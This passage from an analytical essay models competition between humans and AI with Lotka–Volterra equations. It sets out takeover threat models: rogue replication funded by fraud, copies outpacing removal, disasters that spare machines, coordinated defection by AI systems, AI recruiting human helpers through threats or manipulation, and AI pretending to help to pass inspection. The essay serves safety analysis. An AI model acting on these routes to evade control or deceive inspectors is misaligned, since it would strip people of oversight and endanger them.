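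This has the self-reinforcing feedback of founder control, but the head start works differently. In the Lotka–Volterra model an incumbent is safe because it suppresses the challenger, whereas here a large human population is safer because it makes helpful AI more successful. AI grows without limit in both outcomes. Chance also matters more here, because a shock that hits every instance at once doesn't average out. When births and deaths are independent, as in the models by Függer and colleagues, luck matters less as populations grow.

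Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions and note that the parameters are hard to estimate, so the 52% figure is not a forecast. They also assume that AI moves to the favoured f immediately. In their separate simulations, the median time to get close to it was between 12 and 45 human generations, longer than the whole race lasted in the runs above.

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, begins from mutual benefit and adds rules that restrain it, a combination that Chakraborty calls conditional mutualism under governance. The equations have the form

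dx/dt = b − A·x − ν·x³

where x is a list of levels, such as each person's and each AI system's resources, trust and social legitimacy, plus the AI systems' development. Outside support, b, raises the levels, and the cubic term stops runaway growth. The matrix A adds up self-limitation, governance and conflict and subtracts mutual benefit. Chakraborty proves that if the restraining parts outweigh mutual benefit, there is only one equilibrium and every start leads to it. Stronger governance makes that condition easier to meet.

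Chakraborty then simulated a smaller version with four variables: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. Of 1,225 combinations of starting levels of AI development and governance, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI, and 7.0% to a state in which both sides gained little. The same system can't have three different outcomes where the theorem's condition holds, so these settings must not meet it. The outcome depended mostly on the starting level of AI development, and low to moderate levels led to coexistence under most levels of governance. Removing governance led to domination by AI, while too much governance prevented domination but also most of the benefit.

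These percentages count points on a grid, as Fassoni and Braga's measure of protection does, so they depend on the range of starting points and on parameters that Chakraborty chose for illustration. The model also can't represent extinction. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, each species' growth rate is multiplied by its population, so a species at zero stays there. In this model, b raises a level from zero, and "domination" means a lopsided advantage for AI. Like Lo and Zhao's model, it shows that starting conditions can matter between partners as well as between rivals.

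### A fit to Chinese data

Wang and Hu are the only ones here who fitted Lotka–Volterra equations to figures on AI. They paired AI capital, measured by market size, with physical capital in one model and with the urban wage bill in another, using yearly data from 2016 to 2023. With x for AI capital and y for the wage bill, both in billions of yuan, their second model is

dx/dt = x(3.74 − 0.00094x − 0.000081y)

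dy/dt = y(4.48 − 0.000187y + 0.0201x)

AI capital raises both the wage bill and physical capital, and each of these slows the growth of AI capital. Ecologists would call this a predator–prey relation with AI as the prey. Wang and Hu conclude that AI stimulates the rest of the economy and meets only weak resistance. Both models settle at a stable mixture.

The resistance looks weak because the comparison uses raw coefficients, 0.000081 against 0.0201. At the fitted equilibrium, the wage bill is more than 200 times as large as AI capital, and its drag cancels about 95% of AI capital's growth rate. After scaling, the effect on AI capital is 0.52 for the wage bill (a21) and 0.49 for physical capital. An economy at its own capacity would therefore roughly halve the growth of newly arrived AI capital but not stop it. AI capital benefits both the wage bill and physical capital, so neither half of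 the founder-control condition holds.

The model fits the data closely, with average errors of about 6% for AI capital and under 2% for the other two variables, but there are good reasons not to rely on it. Wang and Hu estimate three numbers per equation from eight yearly values, which give only seven year-to-year changes. The wage bill rose by about 10% a year, yet the fitted equation implies that a small wage bill would grow 88-fold in a year. It also implies that without any AI the wage bill would settle at about 24,000 billion yuan, close to its 2016 level. The model therefore attributes nearly all the wage growth since then to AI, at more than 100 yuan of wages for each yuan of AI capital. Two series that both rise every year can easily produce a positive coefficient even when neither affects the other.

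The equilibrium is odd because it puts AI capital at 187 or 198 billion yuan, below the 214 billion already reached in 2023. The 95% confidence intervals exclude zero, but those for the crowding and interaction coefficients all extend almost exactly 20% to either side of the estimate, which sampling error wouldn't normally produce. Several tables also have labels that contradict the equations. The tables for the wage-bill model label the wage bill's effect on AI as AI's effect on labour, and Wang and Hu's advice that labour policy should focus on how firms deploy AI rests partly on that coefficient. The results are weak evidence that AI investment and wages grew together in China, under a government that promoted AI investment and protected wages.

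### Why constant coefficients are the weakest assumption

Even a perfect estimate for 2016 to 2023 might tell little about 2036, because AI's dependence on people can change. A small extension of the equations shows what that would do. Let k be the share of its own upkeep that AI carries out, from mining to repairs, and let people do the rest in proportion to their numbers u. Let q be the restraint that a full human population imposes through laws, shutdowns and competition for resources. The growth rate per AI instance is then

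r2·(k + (1 − k)·u − q·u − v)

The net effect of people on AI is 1 − k − q. If q is 0.3, people help AI on balance until it does 70% of its own upkeep. After that they hold it back, even though their attitudes haven't changed.

When the human population is full (u = 1), a few AI instances grow at a rate of r2·(1 − q) regardless of k, so autonomy doesn't affect whether AI can spread. Autonomy matters when the human population declines, because AI alone settles at a fraction k of its full size. If a12 were 3, AI on its own could keep a small human population from recovering only if k were above one third.

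That would be well short of the full automation that Richards and colleagues have in mind. But the extension assumes that AI can replace human work bit by bit. If one missing step, such as making a spare part, stops the whole supply chain, k stays near zero until the last step is automated, and the exception that Richards and colleagues make is the right test. How replaceable the steps are is an empirical question about industry that none of these models addresses.

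Growth in the AI population can also change the interaction, even without new technology or a change in how people behave. In another version of Lo and Zhao's model, people can restore only a fixed amount per shock, so each AI instance gets less help as the population grows. If AI has some capacity to repair itself and can grow without people, the favoured share of aligned behaviour eventually falls to zero and stays there. The change can be abrupt when a lineage can invest in self-repair, because selection keeps all of its insurance with people until self-repair gives a better return, then moves all of it to self-repair.

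People choose the restraint q, whereas yeasts do not choose how they affect their rivals. People can raise it because they foresee harm or lower it to get ahead of a competitor. Raising it also changes which systems survive. Lo and Zhao give an example in which helping people reduces an AI instance's reproduction by 10%, pretending to help reduces it by 15%, replicating outside human control reduces it by 20%, and inspectors misjudge one instance in ten. Actually helping is then the best strategy only if the penalty for failing inspection reduces reproduction by between about 12% and 56%. If the penalty is smaller, openly selfish instances do best. If it is larger, instances that pretend to help do best, because honest instances sometimes fail inspection by mistake and the penalty is too high.

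## Could fast copying overcome humanity's head start?

Fast copying alone probably could not overcome humanity's head start. If people and AI systems suppressed each other strongly enough for founder control, people could keep a small AI population shrinking as long as they shut copies down faster than new ones started. The head start would not protect them if AI grew large while people still paid for its growth, if a disaster weakened people and spared the machines, or if the world's chips could run more copies than people could hold back. The last possibility deserves the most attention, because computing capacity has been doubling every seven to nine months.

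### Who controls copying now

An AI model is a file that can be copied quickly, but running the copies takes chips, electricity and money. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reports an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips in January 2026. The chips together need over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. Epoch AI also estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

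People also finance AI's growth. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Lo and Zhao note that people still have considerable influence over which AI systems are deployed, funded and replicated.

Spare chips may soon be hard to find. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power if current trends continue, mainly for long tasks done by AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. In a shortage, a copy runs only if someone outbids other users for a chip. A copy that nobody wanted to run would need its own money or a way to use other people's chips unnoticed.

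This gives people a stronger position than an incumbent has in the Lotka–Volterra equations. A plant that arrives first can only use up light and water, while chip owners can refuse to sell access to their chips. Because there are so few large owners, a handful of decisions could stop most of the copying in the world. For the same reason, a handful of security failures could open a lot of hardware to an intruder. The owners also make their money by renting chips out, which gives them a reason not to refuse.

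### Copying the minority's methods

The strategy-stealing assumption, as AI researchers call it, is one argument that a human majority would keep its place. If AI systems with goals of their own controlled 1% of the world's resources and people controlled the other 99%, people could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI systems have. Each group could do whatever the AI systems did to gain influence, with help from AI that works for it. By symmetry, each group should on average end up with as much influence as the AI systems, so people would keep 99%. The influence has to be flexible, such as money or territory, because people haven't yet decided what they want from the distant future.

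Founder control makes a stronger prediction, which is that the majority's share grows. With equal growth rates and both scaled coefficients equal to a, the earlier formula for the ratio w of AI to people (v/u) becomes

(1/w)·dw/dt = r·(a − 1)·(v − u)

When a is one, the right-hand side is zero and the ratio never changes, as in the strategy-stealing argument. When a is 1.5, people are at 0.9 of their capacity and AI is at 0.1 of its own, the ratio starts to fall at a rate of 0.4·r and keeps falling until the AI population is gone.

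The extra gain must come from something a majority can do and a minority can't copy. Large groups can pass laws, inspect data centres and close bank accounts, but a group with 1% of the world's resources can't outlaw the other 99%. A bare majority is enough only if the two sides harm each other about equally. In the recurring example, where a12 is 3 and a21 is 1.5, people's share grows only if it is above 80% of the combined scaled numbers.

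The strategy-stealing assumption can fail in several ways, and most of them favour AI. The most serious is that people may be unable to build capable AI that reliably does what they want. Building a very capable AI and letting it work for you would then be a good strategy only for the AI.

People also spend most of their resources on living. If they invested only a tenth of their 99% in future influence while the AI systems invested all of their 1%, the AI systems would make about 9% of the total investment. That would raise the AI systems' influence about ninefold, though the increase might not repeat.

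People's bodies are also a liability, because an AI could threaten to release an engineered disease and people couldn't make the same threat in return. Machines have weak points too, such as chip factories and power grids, so it isn't obvious which side is more fragile. Finally, the argument assumes that neither side can wipe out the other in a surprise attack, since a majority can't copy a plan it doesn't know about.

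In the equations, these failures raise a12 or lower a21 without changing the size of either population. A 99% majority can therefore lose if the coefficients are unequal enough.

### How many copies could run

The case against incumbency usually starts from the number of possible copies. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, the writer Holden Karnofsky estimates how many copies of the first human-level AI could run on the hardware that its developer used to train it. He takes his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power such an AI would need, and he assumes that it arrives around 2036. The calculation has three steps:

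- Training the model takes 10^30 arithmetic operations.
- Running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second, so the training budget would pay for 10^16 seconds of running time.
- A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years, or 300 million copies running for a year each.

That is about 6% of the world's working-age population of 5 billion, and more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces. Karnofsky expects the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run on less computing power. Each copy is assumed to be able to do anything a person can do remotely from a computer.

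Only the ratio of the two inputs matters, so a tenfold error in either one changes the answer tenfold. Karnofsky says that the central assumptions in Cotra's report would give even more copies. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so the world's entire stock of AI chips in January 2026 would have taken roughly two years to complete his hypothetical training run. If each copy needed 10^14 operations per second, the same chips could have run roughly 150 million copies at once, or about one for every fifty people. This is an upper limit for a hypothetical model, because it assumes that every AI chip in the world does nothing else.

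The known numbers are far smaller. According to Lo and Zhao, OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. The worldwide total must be much larger, because other companies also run agents and most agents work on ordinary tasks. But people chose to run all of these agents.

A narrower question is how many copies could run without permission, a scenario safety researchers call rogue replication. Suppose such copies earned $300 million a year from online fraud and an H100 cost $2 an hour to rent. One chip would cost about $17,500 a year, so the income would pay for about 17,000 chips, or 0.1% of the January 2026 stock. At ten copies per chip, as in Karnofsky's assumptions, that makes 170,000 copies. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional offshoot of the *AI 2027* scenario, has a similar figure of about 100,000 rogue instances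 by November 2026, and about a million in early 2027.

Hardware and the amount of money fraud can bring in both limit this growth. If fraud income stays at $300 million while the world's stock of chips triples, the rogue share falls from 0.1% to less than 0.04%. Chip owners could also vet their customers better, and chipmakers could be more careful about who gets the newest chips. A rogue population of a million would be a serious problem for the police and its fraud victims, but it would still be tiny compared with the number of AI systems that people run on purpose.

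### Speed against resistance

The earlier results on growth rates seem to favour people strongly. A challenger that grows ten times as fast as the incumbent had to start with more than twice its own carrying capacity to displace a full incumbent population, and the gap in growth rates between AI and people is much wider than that. The world's population has rarely grown by more than 2% a year, while Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Taken literally, the equations imply that a full human population would be safe from any number of copies the hardware could run.

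This conclusion depends on the equations' assumption that a population that copies itself twice as fast also loses members to its rival twice as fast. That assumption only partly fits AI. A company that rents out servers can delete a thousand copies as easily as it can start them. But if copies are hiding, investigators need time to find them, and faster copying doesn't speed up the search.

Suppose instead that people remove copies at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast the AI copies itself. A small AI population then grows if it doubles in less time than people take to remove half of it.

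| Doubling time without removal | Time people take to remove half | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5 days | The population halves every 17 days or so |
| 7 days | 10 days | It doubles every 23 days or so |
| 3 days | 5 days | It doubles every 7 or 8 days |

In this version, faster copying does help. If investigators remove half of the copies every five days, a population that doubles weekly dies out, but one that doubles every three days spreads.

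Such rapid doubling lasts only as long as there are unguarded machines to occupy. A population that starts from one copy needs about 17 doublings to reach 170,000, which takes four months if it doubles weekly and less than three weeks if it doubles daily. After that, it can grow only as fast as it gets more chips, and a response that takes weeks is fast enough. Fast copying therefore matters most just after a breach, before the machines' owners understand what happened.

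### Eight doublings with people's help

The discussion so far has covered an AI population that grows against resistance. It could avoid that resistance by growing while people are still buying the chips, as it does now. The illustration below uses invented starting numbers and measured growth rates.

Suppose people are at their carrying capacity, AI is at 0.1% of its own, and the coefficients are those of the recurring example. If both grew equally fast, AI would have to reach 25% of its carrying capacity before people turned against it, which is a 250-fold increase, or about eight doublings. The time needed depends on which measure of computing growth is used to estimate the growth of the AI population.

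| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time for a 250-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of AI computing power since 2022 | 3.3× | 7.0 months | 56 months |
| The same stock during 2025 | 3× | 7.6 months | 60 months |
| Capacity added each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9.1 months | 72 months |
| Capacity for running agents, over a recent year | 4.6× | 5.5 months | 43 months |

The first figure comes from Epoch AI's data on chip sales. The third comes from its October 2026 analysis and covers newly added capacity, not the whole stock. New capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, when demand surged after ChatGPT's release, and has grown more slowly since. If it keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will slow to the same rate, so a doubling time of nine months is probably a better guide to the next few years than seven. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they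 aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the same year, while the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, because the number of agents a chip can serve also depends on its memory and its links to other chips. If we count the AI population as the number of running copies, this row is the most relevant, but it covers only one year.

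People would have to keep paying for most of this time. If they withdrew support after six doublings, AI would be at 6.4% of its capacity and would face the full resistance assumed in the recurring example. If its intrinsic growth rate were equivalent to tripling every year, it would start shrinking at a rate of almost 50% per year.

The 25% mark is also too low for such a fast challenger, because it applies when both sides grow at the same rate. In the version of the equations where r2 multiplies everything, a much faster AI population would still lose after eight doublings, or even after the ten that would fill its capacity. The illustration is worrying because the coefficients are unlikely to stay the same for five years. By then, companies, hospitals and armies would rely on many of these copies. Shutting them down would harm people far more than it would have at the start, so a21 would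 probably be much lower.

### When the room for copies outgrows the resistance

Chips rarely stand idle for long, so the stock of chips may be a better measure of AI's carrying capacity, K2, than of its population. On this reading, AI is always close to its carrying capacity. If each copy and each person keeps the same effect, founder control lasts only while K2 passes through a limited range. As before, the upper end of that range is the lower end multiplied by the product of the raw coefficients.

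We can use the measured growth rates to estimate how quickly K2 would cross that range. In the recurring example, the product is 4.5, a little over two doublings. At seven to nine months per doubling, the head start would decide the outcome for 15 to 20 months. With a product of two, that period would be only seven to nine months, and even with a product of 100 it would be only four or five years. If the capacity to run agents is what counts, and it keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, K2 would cross the range in the recurring example in just under a year.

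Once K2 has left the range in which starting numbers matter, no head start helps. Starting numbers matter so briefly in this contest that even a lead lasting centuries can't be what protects people. A limit on K2 protects them, and the number of people matters mainly because it determines where that limit must be set.

People could keep the range from passing in two ways. They could slow the building of chips and data centres, which is a decision for governments and a few companies. Or they could make resistance grow as fast as the hardware, for example by using trusted AI systems to find and stop the others. Each person would then hold back more copies every year, and a21 would stay the same. The second option is strategy-stealing again, and it fails for the same reason, because people would need to know which systems they can trust.

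### A disaster that spares the machines

Fast growth is most dangerous when a shock reduces the incumbent but not the challenger. In the recurring example, an incumbent that falls below 57% of its capacity can lose to almost any surviving group of a much faster challenger.

The human population would recover slowly. If it could grow by 3% a year in an empty world, it would need nearly forty years to climb from 30% to 57% of its carrying capacity, even without a rival. In that time, an AI population that doubled every nine months would have time to double about fifty times, although the surviving people would slow its growth and it would run out of chips long before the fiftieth doubling.

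An engineered disease would be a shock of this kind, and Karnofsky includes biological weapons among the technologies a large AI population might develop. But such a disease would also harm today's AI systems. With most power station workers and chip engineers dead or at home, data centres would start to fail, and nobody would replace the broken parts. A long power cut would hit AI much harder than people, who managed without electricity for most of their history. Humanity's head start is therefore safest from shocks while AI depends on human labour. Each step towards automated mines, factories and repairs makes a disaster that affects only people more useful to a hostile AI.

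A shock can also reduce people's strength without killing anyone. If u measures the resources that people can direct against AI, a large war between states would lower it sharply, and both sides might hand more decisions to AI systems to win.

### Losing ground without a fight

People could also lose their position without any AI system harming them, because they own a shrinking part of a growing economy. Something similar happened to the landowning aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, it held most of the capital, which was land, and controlled the political system. Although it had the wealth to make the huge investments that factories and railways needed, industrialists who had often started with small loans overtook it within one or two centuries, in many countries without a political revolution.

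The landowners had the wrong kind of capital for the new economy, and they couldn't easily buy into it. Most of the growth came from new firms that nobody could identify in advance, and a firm that funds its expansion from its own profits doesn't need to sell shares to outsiders. The landowners also knew less about a factory's prospects than its owner did, so they couldn't charge a rent that captured all the gain.

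Small losses of ownership compound as the economy grows. If people own everything at the start and 1% of their share passes to AI systems in each round, meaning each time the economy turns over its capital, their share halves in 69 rounds. At 10% per round, it halves in seven. Faster growth shortens each round, so the more productive AI becomes, the sooner people's share declines.

People's wealth could rise every year while their share fell towards zero, and in the Lotka–Volterra equations a rival that makes the incumbent richer does it no harm. But people would lose control, which the equations measure only if the populations represent shares of power.

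One weakness of the analogy is that industrialists could own factories in their own names and an AI system can't. For capital to pass entirely from people to AI systems, the systems would need the legal right to own property, or people who hold property for them and do what they ask. Governments could refuse to allow the first and try to prevent the second. But legal ownership gives limited control. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and if AI systems ran the company, shareholders might not notice that their votes had stopped mattering.

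*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, extends this concern from the ownership of capital to human influence over society's key systems. They argue that even incremental progress in AI could erode this influence until the loss amounts to an existential catastrophe, without a hostile AI or any single breakthrough. One reason to take this seriously is that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI did more of the work and fighting, and its owners paid more of the taxes, those institutions would have less need to please the public.

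Under founder control, a head start protects the incumbent only if it suppresses the challenger, so it does not protect humanity when people willingly give AI influence. Kulveit and colleagues recommend moderating the growth of AI's influence and finding ways to strengthen people's own. They expect this to take international coordination, comprehensive regulation and a good deal of new research.

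*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two such gradual accounts, including this one, for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while people gradually lose influence. The criticism is fair, since uninterrupted progress depends on somebody paying for ever more chips, and people who see their influence shrinking might stop paying. But gradual losses are easy to accept one at a time, and no company or country in a race wants to be the first to stop.

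### What numbers leave out

All these calculations count copies or chips, but the outcome depends just as much on what each copy can do. If better training doubled the harm each copy could do, a12 would double, as it would after another seven to nine months of building chips. However, when Epoch AI tested six models on its own work tasks in November 2026, none met the standard it sets for its employees. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the top two models in its index of AI capabilities. The tasks came from a single organisation, but the result is a reason not to treat 150 million possible copies as 150 million skilled workers.

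A single copy of an AI model can also be worth far more than its share of the running copies. Unlike an animal that arrives alone on an island, a stolen copy brings with it the results of everything its developer spent on training. If a developer spent $100 billion training a model and one copy got away, that copy might start with no money or chips of its own, yet a rival company might pay a large part of the $100 billion for it, or lend it chips to run on. Measuring its strength by the number of running copies would therefore greatly underestimate it.

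The human side is just as hard to count, since not everyone would resist. If a21 is 1.5 when everyone resists, and people who don't resist do nothing, a rare AI population shrinks only if more than two thirds of people resist. If each of the others instead helps AI as much as a resister hinders it, more than five sixths must resist. Karnofsky expects AI systems to look for such helpers, by manipulating or threatening people or by promising to treat them well later. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with only a few hundred soldiers. Two years later, after smallpox had killed many of its people, the Aztec Empire fell to an army made up mostly of its neighbours and subjects.

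AI systems that people rely on could also change sides, and each one that does would weaken the incumbent and strengthen the challenger. Suppose that AI systems working for people provide a fifth of the incumbent's strength, while hostile ones stand at 10% of their own capacity. The ratio of challenger to incumbent is 0.1, well below the threshold of 0.25 for equal growth rates. If the friendly systems defect and are as strong on the other side, the incumbent falls to 0.8, the challenger rises to 0.3, and the ratio becomes 0.375. This puts the hostile systems above the threshold, and on course to win, without any additional copying.

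For that to happen, the AI systems would have to act together. Some people expect systems belonging to many companies and governments to keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this wouldn't help if the systems shared goals that conflicted with people's and were willing to coordinate, because then only each side's total strength would count. If ten families of AI models were each at 3% of AI's capacity, they would be above the threshold together, but any one acting alone would have only an eighth of what it needed.

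There is limited evidence on whether AI agents would cooperate. In the OpenAI evaluation that Lo and Zhao cite, hundreds of agents joined the same intrusion, but they were in the same test and had the same task. Agents from competing developers, with different training and owners, might share a goal much less often or find it harder to trust one another.
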